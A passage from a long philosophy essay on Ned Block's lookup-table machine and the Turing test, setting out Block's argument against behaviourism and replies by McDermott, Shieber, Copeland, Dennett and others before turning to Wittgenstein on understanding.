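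He then imagines that a very large and clever team, with a very large grant, picks out all the sensible strings and records them on tape. To make the replies convincing, the team might answer as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer silly questions. The machine uses the tape as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B.
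3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one at random, and prints its fourth sentence.
5. The machine and the judge continue in this way until the hour is up.

*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) gives an example in which the judge types "It's so sunny today" and the machine replies "Gee, the forecast was for rain." The judge admits to having lied, and the machine answers "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" A person who gave this answer would have noticed the trick and been pleased to have got past it, but the machine has only compared three sentences with the beginnings of its recorded strings.

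The machine can't discuss this morning's news, because the programmers finished their work before it happened. Block replies that ignorance of current events is not a sign of stupidity, and that the programmers could have made the machine imitate someone like Robinson Crusoe, who has heard no news for twenty-five years.

### The same machine as a tree

In another version, the programmers write one reply to each opening remark the judge might make. Under each reply they list everything the judge might say next, and write one reply to each of those remarks, and so on for the whole hour. The result is a tree in which every path from top to bottom is a conversation. In an example Block gave later, the judge types "Explain general relativity" and a character called Aunt Bubbles answers "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." If the judge then types a row of x's and y's, she says that her nephew warned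 her about weird messages.

This machine only has to keep track of its place in the tree, which it reaches by following the branch that matches each of the judge's remarks. Each place belongs to only one conversation, so the programmers can supply a different answer to "Why?" at each place where the judge might ask it.

McDermott points out that the programmers would also have to store how long the machine should pause before each answer. If a judge asks Aunt Bertha to add 347 and 702, and then to divide 40,803 by 203, she should take longer over the division. If the pauses were equally long, the judge could tell that the answers came from a machine.

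If the programmers have made no mistakes, either version can answer sensibly whatever the judge types. Its success isn't luck, and unlike a two-way radio, it doesn't relay a person's answers. It therefore has the capacity that the behavioural account identifies with intelligence, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

### How big is the table?

Block takes from the psychologist George Miller an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. If any meaningful sentence can stand in any of the 100 positions, the number of strings is

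(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

The tree is much smaller, because the programmers have to allow for everything the judge might say but need only one reply each time. Suppose the judge can make only three different remarks, each remark has two sensible replies, and the conversation lasts for two exchanges. The list then contains 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 strings, whereas the tree has 3 × 3 = 9 branches. On Block's figures, the judge makes 50 of the 100 remarks, so the tree has

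(10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰

branches. This is the square root of the previous number, but it is still far too large for anyone to build the tree.

These figures are very rough, but no plausible choice of assumptions makes the machine practical. The number of strings includes meaningful sentences, most of which would not be sensible replies to a given remark, and leaves out the misspellings and gibberish that a judge may type. McDermott allows the judge messages of up to 500 characters, made mostly from 10,000 common words, and estimates that there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn. Over fifty turns this comes to 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ branches, although his draft gives the total as about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports about 10²²²⁷⁸ from the version he published in 2014.

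### Why an impossible machine might still count

Some defenders of behavioural accounts think that these physical limits rescue the account. Block accepts that the machine is "only logically possible, not physically possible", but thinks logical possibility is enough to refute the account. "Every flying bird has feathers" is a claim about actual birds, so imagining a featherless flying bird doesn't refute it. But a definition of "bachelor" that allowed for married bachelors would be wrong even if every man it covered happened to be single. A behaviourist who says that being intelligent just is being able to answer sensibly is offering a definition. Block says that if the behaviourist is right, an unintelligent machine that passes Turing's test should be as impossible as a married bachelor, even in a universe with very different physical laws.

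A behaviourist could say instead that the link between intelligence and sensible answers is a law of psychology. Block replies that the laws ruling out the machine are physical, such as limits on how much information fits into a given space. In a world where matter was infinitely divisible, the whole tape might fit inside a human head, and people there might have the same psychology as we do. The machine would then break no law of psychology. This reply is less secure than the point about definitions, because we don't usually expect psychological laws to hold whatever the physics. Block also complains that nobody has given any reason to think the supposed law would be useful to psychologists.

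### The argument step by step

Block draws two conclusions from the machine, one against the behavioural account and one in favour of psychologism. His argument can be set out like this:

1. If the behavioural account is a correct analysis of intelligence, then in every logically possible case, anything that can answer sensibly whatever anyone says to it is intelligent.
2. The lookup-table machine is logically possible.
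3. It can answer sensibly whatever anyone says to it.
4. It is not intelligent.
5. Therefore the behavioural account is false.
6. The programmers could give the machine exactly the answers that some intelligent person would give.
7. The machine and that person would then be alike in everything they say and would say, and the relevant difference between them would be in how they produce it.
8. Therefore whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it.

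Step 2 seems true, because a finite list involves no contradiction and anyone could build a small version of such a machine for a language of ten words and conversations of three remarks. Step 3 follows from the description of the machine, at least for conversations of a fixed length. Defenders of behavioural accounts have disputed whether a fixed length is enough.

Step 6 fills a gap that Block acknowledges. A tape of sensible answers need not match what any actual person would say, so the example as first described doesn't include two beings that behave exactly alike. Block therefore suggests that the programmers could use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out what she would say in every case. With this addition, the example also counts against the view that two beings cannot differ mentally unless they differ in their actual or potential behaviour. Block credits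 White with pointing out that many philosophers who reject behaviourism, such as Donald Davidson, hold this view.

Step 4 rests on intuition. Even McDermott, who rejects the argument, says that almost everyone who hears it accepts this step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious, because the machine does process information, and that together with its behaviour might be enough for some level of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the fault is in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processes. If that is right, Block's second conclusion does not follow.

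The intuition that the machine doesn't understand is still common. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) treats it as clearly correct and proposes a measure on which large tables score almost nothing. A table of m replies, each taking b bits to store, scores log₂m ÷ mb. A thousand replies of 100 bits each score about 0.0001, and a million score about 0.0000002. The measure explains the intuition but doesn't support it, because it gives systems lower scores for using more storage, and somebody who thinks that only the answers matter has no reason to use such a measure.

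### A robot with stored movements

A behaviourist might drop the claim about conversation and define intelligence as the capacity to act sensibly in every situation, including when catching a ball or comforting a child. Block thinks a machine that looks up its responses could do this too, provided that its senses can receive only finitely many different inputs in a finite time.

Typed remarks are finite in number, but light and sound seem to vary continuously. Block imagines covering all your sense organs with a surface that rounds off every stimulus, so that a value of 0.111… becomes 0.11. He claims that if the rounding were fine enough, it would make no difference to your mind or behaviour. But he prefers an argument that doesn't depend on human physiology. Suppose Martians have eyes like film cameras, which send the brain a series of pictures in black and white dots. If they otherwise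 resembled us closely, nobody would say that these eyes made them unintelligent. A picture with 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰, and a sequence of ten such pictures has about 10³⁰¹. Because these numbers are finite, programmers could in principle list every possible sequence and store a movement to follow each one.

McDermott quotes a passage in which the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson describe a similar machine. Its tree begins with every combination of pressure, light, gravity and so on that could affect a creature's body at the first moment of its life, and supplies a response at every later moment. Peacocke's brainless body would be a robot of this kind if it carried its computer in its skull.

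McDermott doubts that anyone has described such a tree precisely enough to imagine it. If it covers only physically possible sequences of stimuli, the programmers need a model of everything that might happen nearby, including jets passing overhead and people who want to play ping-pong. If it covers every mathematically possible sequence, nearly all of them are random noise. The second option seems as manageable as the typed version. Aunt Bubbles stores a reply to a row of x's and y's, and the robot could store a response to sensory input that turned into static, perhaps sitting down and calling for help.

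### Whose jokes are they?

Block says that all the intelligence the machine shows is "that of its programmers". He rejects the objection that the same is true of any program. If engineers ever build an intelligent machine, they will presumably give it general ways of learning and solving problems. Whatever it works out by using them will be its own achievement, just as our intelligence is our own even if we owe most of it to our parents' efforts. When the lookup-table machine makes a pun, by contrast, one of the programmers has already thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation, so she deserves the credit for it.

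Ordinary chess programs show that this distinction is real. Many play their opening moves from a stored book and calculate later ones. We credit a clever book move to the player who discovered it, but the program may also calculate a clever move that none of its programmers would have found.

### Has Block changed the meaning of "intelligent"?

We normally judge people's intelligence by what they say and do, so Block may seem to be recommending a new use of the word when he adds a condition about what goes on inside. He replies that we already withdraw our praise for Jones's chess when we learn that he copies his moves from the two grandmasters he is playing. But Jones would play badly against one grandmaster alone. The lookup-table machine has no such weakness, so the comparison isn't enough to show that we already use the word as Block does.

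His appeal to Putnam is more useful. If "intelligent" works as Putnam thought "polio" did, something can pass all our usual tests and turn out not to be intelligent. This answers the charge of redefinition, but it doesn't show that "intelligent" works that way. A behaviourist who thinks intelligence is like fluency in Italian will say that it has no hidden nature to discover.

The appeal to Putnam is also open to a charge of chauvinism. If the word "intelligence" belongs to beings that work as we do, a different kind of system could call its own condition "shmintelligence", point out that we lack it, and ask why our condition is better. Block answers that his objection is to the machine's lack of the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, not to its difference from us. This richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem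 solving. He wishes he could say more about it, but he thinks a counterexample doesn't require a fuller account. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better definition. This is a fair point about method, but we are more certain that paper clips aren't alive than that something able to discuss anything for an hour has no thoughts.

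### What if people worked like this?

Block admits he isn't sure what he would say if scientists discovered that human beings, himself included, process information just as the machine does. One possibility is that "intelligence" refers to whatever kind of processing human beings actually use, in which case he would have to concede that the machine was intelligent. He thinks this is no threat to his view. An atheist must likewise admit that if he were God, God would exist, but he can still be an atheist. Block is committed only to the claim that we don't work like the machine, and he thinks both common sense and psychological experiments support it. If we did work like the machine, we could explain your reply to a new remark this morning only by supposing that someone had long ago recorded both the remark and the reply and put them in your brain.

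In a note, however, Block suggests a different answer: the word "intelligent" applies to our kind of processing only if that processing meets a minimum standard, and looking up strings does not. It would follow that if we worked like the machine, we would not be intelligent either, which is much harder to accept. A woman who read the scientists' report and concluded that she had never had a thought would surely suspect a mistake somewhere. The objection shows that our confidence that the machine isn't intelligent depends partly on our being sure that we don't work like it, though it doesn't show that Block contradicts himself.

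### A machine made by accident

So far there seem to be two reasons to call the machine unintelligent. People wrote its answers, and it finds them by a very simple process. Block separates these reasons by imagining an identical machine formed by a cosmic accident, with every sensible conversation recorded on its tape by chance. No one's intelligence produced its replies, but Block thinks it would be just as unintelligent as the original machine, because it works in the same elementary way.

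He therefore says that the programmers' machine is unintelligent because its answers are "mere echoes", and he stresses "mere". An actor also echoes the playwright, but he understands his lines and can think about them. The machine only matches what the judge types and prints what comes next.

Suppose that at one place in the tree the machine stores 1,049 as the answer to 347 + 702, and someone erases that entry from the tape. The machine's answer to 702 + 347 would not change, nor would its answer to the original sum a minute later in the conversation, because it stores those elsewhere. A person who forgot how to carry a digit would get many sums wrong, because she uses the same method for all of them. The machine has no method for sums, or for anything else except finding its place in the tree. This may be part of what Block means by a lack of richness, though a behaviourist can ask why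 intelligence should require one method to serve many purposes if the answers would be the same.

The accidental machine makes Block's position clearer but somewhat less appealing. People who accept his verdict because the programmers thought of all the jokes can't use that reason here. They have to judge the matching and printing alone, and the comparison with a toaster is a little less obviously right for a process that produced an hour of good conversation without help from any mind.

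### Martians who think differently

At the start of his paper, Block denies that anything intelligent must work as we do, even if the way a system works can disqualify it from being intelligent. He imagines that we meet Martians who behave just like human beings. We learn their language, enjoy their films and write for their journals. Psychologists from both planets then find that Martian and human minds work very differently.

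Block describes the differences as if they were engineering decisions. Someone who wants a machine to draw conclusions from English sentences could store the sentences in English and give the machine rules for reasoning with them directly. Or she could have it translate each sentence into an artificial language that makes its logical form plain, which would simplify the rules but add the work of translation. Block thinks that if humans and Martians differed in a whole series of choices like this one, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent.

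Psychologism allows him to say so because it makes a weak claim about mechanisms:

- **Psychologism** implies that there is at least one kind of processing that cannot produce intelligent behaviour, however sensible the behaviour looks.
- **Chauvinism** about mechanisms would say that there is one kind of processing, namely ours, that must produce all intelligent behaviour.

The lookup-table machine supports the claim about psychologism but not the chauvinist one. Someone can know that arsenic is not food without believing that all food must contain the same ingredient. Block also doubts that unintelligent systems that give sensible answers would share any interesting kind of processing. Besides machines with vast memories, he imagines a computer that predicts your answers by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He calls that computer only "arguably" unintelligent.

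Dummett's remark about Martians and robots that speak as we do is therefore partly right. Block agrees that a different mechanism is not in itself an objection. He disagrees only if Dummett meant that no mechanism could be an objection.

### A new objection or an old one?

Block calls the machine an extension of the perfect pretender, but also denies that it is strictly a perfect actor. Both remarks are defensible, because the machine and the pretender are alike only in that each shows the usual signs of a mental state that, according to the critic, it doesn't have.

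The machine is better counted as a new objection. Block argues that nobody could perfectly feign intelligence, but his argument applies only to beings whose answers come from their mental states, and the machine has no mental states.

The machine is also harder to judge than the pretender. A man who feigns pain knows that he feels none and could admit it. Nothing the machine prints could count as an admission, because even if it told a judge that it had no thoughts, that would only be another reply the programmers had found sensible for Aunt Bertha to give.

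## How have defenders of behavioural accounts answered the lookup-table machine?

Block's lookup-table machine would be too large to fit in the universe. Block thinks this does not defend the behavioural account, because a definition has to hold in every possible case. But the size limit matters to a judge who has just talked to a real machine and wants to know whether its answers came from a table. Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle and that no conversation could logically guarantee intelligence, but he argues that a series of conversations, each about a minute long, can rule out memorised answers with a negligible chance of error.

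### Catching a machine that has memorised its answers

Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof, which the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover and becomes more confident with each correct answer, rather than checking the proof line by line as a reader can with an ordinary one.

Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that nobody could turn one into the other by moving the dots around. Victoria can't check this herself because it would take too long. So she secretly picks one network at random, rearranges its dots, and asks Peter which one she started from. If the networks differ and he can tell them apart, he will always answer correctly. If they are the same network drawn twice, her rearranged copy matches both and he can only guess. He would guess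 right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts, so twenty correct answers in a row give Victoria good reason to believe him.

A judge can test for a general capacity in a similar way. If someone throws darts at random at a board and three-quarters of them land on red, a good deal of the board is probably red, and the more darts he has thrown, the surer he can be. Shieber counts a machine as having a general capacity to converse if it would respond sensibly to at least half of everything a judge might put to it. Suppose a judge picks k sequences of remarks at random and the machine deals sensibly with more than three-quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity would do so well is less than

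e^(−k/16),

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

This exposes a machine that types at random and gets lucky. It also exposes one that has memorised too little. If the machine knew what the judge was going to ask, it would need to store only those answers. Because it doesn't know, it has to be ready for at least half of what he might ask, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the test. Shieber works out how long the test must be before no table could cover them:

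1. On current physical theory, the smallest region that could hold one bit of information is about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. A cubic metre could therefore hold at most 10¹⁰⁵ bits.
2. The part of the universe that could affect us has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits. Shieber raises this to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe.
3. Each new character of ordinary English carries about one bit of information, because what came before makes most continuations unlikely. The number of things a judge might plausibly type therefore doubles with each character, and reaches 10²⁰⁰ after roughly 670 characters, or 140 words.
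4. At a speaking rate of 200 words a minute, this takes less than a minute.

The required length of the test barely depends on how much information the universe can hold. If it could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the test would have to last about 800 words, or four minutes. Shieber also rejects Block's suggestion that the whole tape might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. Work on gravity and quantum theory indicates that a region's surface area limits how much information it can contain, however finely its matter divides.

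Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, adds that the machine has to fetch its answers from wherever it stores them. If a store of radius r holds αr³ bits, and speech carries β bits a second, the longest test the machine can prepare for is

t = log₂(αr³) ÷ β.

At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, β is about 16.7, and a store as large as the universe supports a test of 36.6 seconds. But light covers less than a tenth of the distance to the Sun in that time, and nothing stored farther away than light can travel during the test could affect the conversation. A store that reaches only as far as light travels in 36.6 seconds supports a test of 27.2 seconds. Repeating the calculation with this shorter time gives 27.1 seconds, and further repetitions hardly change it. This result doesn't depend on the age or size of the universe.

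| Assumptions about the store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, with instant signals | 36.6 seconds |
| Signals travel at the speed of light and must cross the store's radius once during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| Signals must travel out and back once | 26.9 seconds |
| Surface area, not volume, limits the information | about 18 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

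Even the longest of these would hardly count as a Turing test, so any machine that passes a real one is not reading from a complete table.

A machine that passes the test might still be doing something unintelligent. Block suggested that a much smaller machine could do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. The test could use only the 850 words of Basic English, and the machine could combine a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. The small vocabulary would not help much, because it still allows about 10²⁹ strings of ten words. If only one in 10¹⁵ of them made sense, fifty turns would still give more than 10⁷⁰⁰ conversations.

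The tricks might shrink the table more, but McDermott doubts they would leave the machine as stupid as before. If the judge says his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine to recall it, the table needs a separate branch for every name he might have given. A programmer can merge these branches by having the machine store the name and insert it where needed. The machine then has a rudimentary memory of what the judge told it, and each further reduction makes it more like a program that works out its answers. McDermott says nobody has shown how to shrink the table significantly without serious research in artificial intelligence.

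Shieber's evidence also counts only for the person who asks the questions. A demonstrator who knows which topics a machine can handle can produce a flawless transcript by keeping to them. Someone who reads it later can't tell whether the questions were chosen freely, just as a stranger who saw only Peter's answers couldn't tell whether Victoria had told him in advance which network she would pick.

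### A claim about the actual world

The principle behind Turing's test is that whatever plays the imitation game satisfactorily thinks. In his introduction to Turing's paper, Copeland argues that Turing claimed only that this principle is true in the actual world, and that he needed nothing stronger. The lookup-table machine shows that the principle is false in some possible world, one in which a computer can store an astronomically large table and search it in a reasonable time.

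Copeland finds a hint of this answer in a 1952 BBC discussion. The mathematician Max Newman remarked that a machine could find the best move in chess by analysing every possible variation, if one didn't mind waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing replied that this "time factor" was the one question that would involve all the real technical difficulty. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, spells out the reply to Block that these remarks suggest: nobody could build a machine that imitates human intellectual behaviour by looking up answers, and if somebody did, it would take years to answer a question.

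Copeland repeated the argument with Proudfoot in 2009. McDermott quotes them and says that he doesn't see what difference the possible worlds make. The possible worlds matter because a merely possible machine can refute a definition but not a claim about the actual world. Copeland's reply therefore saves Turing's test as a way of finding out whether a machine thinks, but it can't help a behaviourist who says that thinking consists in the capacity to answer sensibly.

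Such a behaviourist might say that his account is a scientific discovery, like the discovery that water is H₂O, and not a definition. Block answers in a note that such an identity, if true, holds in every possible world. A single possible machine that had the capacity but lacked intelligence would therefore refute it too.

### Ruling out exponential growth

Dennett, who responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in Cincinnati in 1978, preferred to amend the definition. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had described the task of intelligence as avoiding an "exponential explosion of search", in which each further step multiplies the work. Under Dennett's amendment, intelligence is the capacity to answer sensibly in a way that avoids this explosion. The lookup-table machine depends on a table that grows exponentially, so it no longer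 seems to count as intelligent.

Block replies that Dennett has accepted psychologism. The amended definition puts a condition, however small, on how a system produces its answers.

He also thinks that Dennett has no good way to interpret "averts". If it means only postponing the explosion until the conversation is over, the table or some trimmed version of it may qualify. If it means avoiding explosive methods altogether, humans may not qualify, because our brains may use methods that work only on the fairly short problems we meet.

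Block adds that an exclusion designed to fit one counterexample gives no protection against the next. He imagines a computer that tracks every particle in your body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so it might run for a year on the equipment it needs for an hour. The computer therefore avoids combinatorial explosion, yet Block thinks that when you do philosophy, it only mimics your doing it. He also suggested that a robot might have no thoughts even if its computer deduced your replies from a full description of your psychology. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that this suggestion went too far. That leaves the particle computer, which is weak evidence against the amendment because Block's verdict on it was only tentative.

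Shieber improves the amendment by forbidding storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He restricts storage because the lookup-table machine's size grows exponentially but its search time doesn't, since it only has to follow one branch of the tree. He thinks this exclusion isn't arbitrary, because it amounts to requiring that a system hasn't memorised its answers. Equivalently, a system must be able to converse for longer than the logarithm of its storage capacity.

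This version seems to escape Block's dilemma. Suppose a human brain can store 10¹⁵ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 50, so at five bits a word, anyone who can keep up a conversation for more than ten words meets the condition. The lookup table fails it in a universe of any size, because the storage it needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

The charge of psychologism still applies, and Shieber accepts that his condition concerns something inside the machine. He argues that a judge can establish from outside that a machine meets it, given the physical limits on storage. That makes the amendment useful for testing machines, but a definition that includes this condition is no longer purely behavioural.

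### Tests without a time limit

The programmers have to know how long the test will last before they can write the table. A behaviourist may therefore say that Block has only found a fault in the design of the test, which should let the judge continue for as long as he likes. Block replies that people have limits too. Even with twelve hours between question and answer for eating and sleeping, few people could keep going for ninety years and nobody could last five hundred, so if intelligence required the capacity for endless conversation, no human would be intelligent.

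It may seem irrelevant that people die. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky say that we have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, and that we fail with very long ones because of boredom, distraction and limited memory. In the same idealised sense, people could presumably converse forever, and the table could not. Block agrees. But he says that to explain this sense, a behaviourist would have to describe language-processing mechanisms that would keep answering if they had unlimited memory, a fairly strong preference for answering sensibly, and protection from emotional signals to stop. A behaviourist can't do that, because it means dividing the mind into parts and saying how they interact.

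The behaviourist could set aside only death from natural causes, which he can describe without mentioning the mind. Block's answer is that people may be unable to erase what they have stored in memory. If so, a woman who lived long enough would eventually run out of room and stop making sense, but she would have been intelligent until then.

Even if people can erase memories, they can hold only a finite amount at one time, and the table's programmers might exploit this limit. If nobody can remember more than two hundred years of conversation, the programmers could loop each string back to its beginning after a thousand years, and the machine could repeat it forever. A being with a far better memory would find the machine intolerably repetitive, but Block says it would find human conversation equally so.

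He also describes a machine whose programmers keep extending the strings during the conversation and reuse tape the machine has already passed. They never see what the judge types, so they aren't answering him. It is even logically possible for the strings to grow by accident, without any programmers. If so, the capacity to converse forever is not sufficient for intelligence either.

These replies succeed against any definition based on how long a system can continue, because for any length of conversation a person could manage, some possible table would last as long. But the behaviourist is right that the table and the person differ. To prepare a tree for two hours instead of one, programmers would have to square the number of branches, whereas a person uses the same brain for both hours. This difference is in how the two systems produce their answers, so a behaviourist who relies on it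 makes the same concession as Dennett.

### Could the table be intelligent?

McDermott denies that we can be sure the machine is unintelligent. He first objects to how Block fills the table. If people imagined all the conversations, he says, the judge is really communicating with those people after a delay, and entering their recordings in the test would be cheating.

McDermott argues for this with a series of cases. If an actor pretends to be Aunt Bertha and answers the judge live, clearly no machine has passed the test. In the next case, 10³⁶⁷ tiny actors each record an answer to one remark that the judge might type next. The judge hears the recording that fits, and he is still talking to an actor. The actors could record answers two remarks ahead, then three, and so on until they have covered the whole hour. McDermott finds no stage at which the judge stops communicating with the actors.

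He therefore fills the table without them. Suppose psychologists have written a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside what her experiences feel like. McDermott thinks that anyone who takes cognitive science seriously must allow for such a program. It has a store of beliefs, such as that her husband's name is Herb. It reads a remark, works out a reply, updates its beliefs and waits for the next remark. McDermott shows how to turn this program into a table without changing anything it would say:

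1. Add a countdown, so that the program stops when the hour is up.
2. After the instruction to read a remark, write a separate branch for every remark that the judge might type.
3. In each branch, work out in advance how the program would reply to that remark and what it would then believe. Replace the instructions for thinking of a reply with an instruction to print it. Make any random choices in advance as well.
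4. Do the same for the next remark in every branch, and continue until time has run out in all of them.
5. Rearrange the branches into a single list. Each entry specifies what to print if the judge has typed certain remarks so far.

The list works just like Block's table. Compilers, which translate software into instructions for a computer, often make small changes of this kind to speed it up. For example, a compiler may replace part of a loop with several copies of the instructions inside it. McDermott asks at what point in the series the program stops being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer.

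McDermott thinks that imagining a clerk who looks things up misleads us. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare the machine to someone who can find square roots only in a printed table, and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott replies that it is a mistake to treat one part of a computer as a person and conclude that the computer has only the thoughts this person would have. He points out that Aunt Bertha, the person the machine imitates, has no memory of sending signals from one part of her brain to another, yet nobody concludes that she can't think.

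If the table is intelligent, its intelligence is hard to locate, because the store of beliefs has disappeared by the end of the transformation. No entry stands for Aunt Bertha's belief that her husband is called Herb. "Herb" is just the stored answer at a huge number of places where the judge asks for his name. McDermott accepts this. He says that any fact about what the program believes is now an enormous but finite list of facts about how it would answer. He thinks Chisholm and Geach's objection to behaviourism fails in this special case, because only a finite number of things can happen during the hour and Aunt Bertha has put her other desires aside.

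The intelligence seems most likely to have been lost at step 3. To work out in advance what the model would say, a computer has to run the model or do something equivalent. If running the model produces thoughts, as McDermott supposes, they occur while the computer is building the table and end before the judge arrives. McDermott describes the transformations as mindless, but his objection to the actors then applies to his own table, which is a recording of the model's thoughts. He could reply that these thoughts, unlike the actors', were the program's own. But the program still need not be thinking during the test, just as a woman who thinks up and records her answers on Monday may be asleep when a machine plays them to the judge on Tuesday.

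It doesn't matter much that the transformation has no sharp boundary, since a man can go bald one hair at a time even though no single hair makes the difference.

A more general problem is that the steps preserve what the program would say, which is all that most users want from a compiler, but McDermott needs them to preserve its mind as well. A functionalist can reply that they destroy the causal relations among inner states that made the original program a thinker. The transformation gives no reason to expect the intelligence to survive unless one already believes that only the answers matter.

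McDermott does show that we can't conclude the machine is unintelligent just from a diagram of its tree. Any program that runs for only an hour can pass through only a finite number of states, so we could draw even an excellent model of Aunt Bertha's mind as a tree of remarks and replies. We also have to know how the machine gets from one place in the tree to the next. Block says his machine does this by matching and printing, and his verdict depends on that.

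### Is something wrong with what the machine says?

Hanoch Ben-Yami's view is almost the opposite of McDermott's. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. He adopts Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

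To defend this position, a behaviourist has to find something wrong with the machine's behaviour. One candidate is that the machine stops after an hour although nothing in it has broken. Another is that the tree version gives the same answers to any two judges who type exactly the same remarks. McDermott notes that judges who compared their conversations might therefore catch it.

A more serious fault is that nothing the machine types depends on its surroundings. If it says that it is raining, it would have said so whatever the weather, and if the room filled with smoke, it would go on chatting about its nephew. Something that used words only in this way probably wouldn't be talking about rain or nephews. If this is why the machine lacks intelligence, we can find that out by considering more of its behaviour than an hour of typing, without looking inside it.

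Block's best answer is the robot that stores a movement for every possible sequence of stimuli. It would look out of the window before mentioning the rain, and leave the room when it smelled smoke. Its table could cover a whole lifetime, so it could talk to one judge after another and appear to remember what it had told the last one. If the robot is as unintelligent as the typing machine, no fault in the typing machine's behaviour can fully explain its lack of intelligence.

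But it is harder to be confident that the robot lacks intelligence. A behaviourist can say that it would be intelligent, and that the typing machine seemed stupid because of faults the robot doesn't share. Block can't use the typing machine to answer this, so he has to persuade us that simple matching could not amount to thought even if it made the robot act as sensibly as a human being for a whole lifetime.

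### Evidence and definitions

James Moor proposed in 1976 treating success in Turing's test as evidence of intelligence. On his view, when a machine does well we have good reason to think it intelligent, but we can change our minds if it later does badly or we discover a lookup table inside it. Proudfoot points out that Block's machine threatens only interpretations that make success a logical guarantee of intelligence, so Moor's has no special advantage over others that avoid this. She also objects that we learn nothing about intelligence from his interpretation except that success in the test indicates it.

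The strength of this kind of evidence depends on which alternative explanations it rules out. Douglas Stalker replied to Moor that a better explanation of a machine's success would be that it was following a computational procedure. Shieber thinks it is hard to say, without assuming an answer to the question in dispute, whether intelligence explains a good conversation better than looking up the replies does. His calculations remove part of this difficulty because they rule out the complete table on physical grounds, without relying on any view about minds.

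Moor, Copeland and Shieber all defend behaviour as evidence, and Block's argument does little to threaten that position, because he never claimed that anyone could build his machine. A behaviourist who wants a definition needs a different reply. If he requires endless conversation, he excludes human beings unless he describes the parts of the mind. If he limits storage, he improves the definition, but it is no longer behavioural. To keep it purely behavioural, he has to say either that the table thinks, which McDermott's transformation makes conceivable but not likely, or that the table fails some wider behavioural standard. If he appeals to a wider standard, he must accept that a robot that met it would be intelligent, even if it only looked up each movement.

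## Do the same results hold for understanding?

Understanding seems to suit a behavioural account even better than intelligence does. A teacher who wants to know whether a boy understands long division sets him some sums. If he can do them all, including kinds he hasn't met before, it would be odd for her to keep wondering whether he understands. Understanding a word, a rule or a language seems to be the ability to use it, and we judge abilities by what people do.

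Understanding also differs from intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, because a person always understands something in particular. Most people who think don't understand Chinese, for example. This difference matters a good deal when we ask whether anyone could pretend to understand.

### The pupil who can go on

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that A writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B tries to find the rule. B suddenly says "Now I can go on!" Wittgenstein asks what mental event at that moment could have been B's understanding. B may have tried out formulas until he hit on n² + n − 1, or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. He may have had only a feeling that it was easy, or have said nothing and simply written 41. B could understand without any one of these events, and none of them is enough, since the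 right formula could occur to someone who had no idea what to do with it. If the formula entitles B to say that he can go on, it does so because of the circumstances, for example that he has learned algebra and used such formulas before.

Wittgenstein thought that "understands" is closely related to "can" and "is able to". We can ask whether a man has been in continuous pain since yesterday, but it is strange to ask whether he has understood a word continuously since yesterday. A chess player also knows the game when he isn't making a move. We talk this way about abilities, not about events in the mind.

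Wittgenstein answered the objection that continuing a series correctly only applies the understanding, which is itself an inner state. He argued that we gain nothing by picturing this state as having a formula in mind, because people can apply a formula in more than one way, and we still have to look at what the pupil does with it. He also doubted that we should describe knowledge of the alphabet as a state of some mental apparatus. If it were one, we ought to have a second way to check for it, by examining how the apparatus is built, but in practice we ask a child to say her letters.

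### Reading without understanding

Wittgenstein then turned to reading, which he defined here as saying aloud what is on the page, whether or not the reader understands it. Vinten (2013), in *§156*, quotes Peter Hacker's explanation that the example has to leave out understanding because it is meant to clarify understanding.

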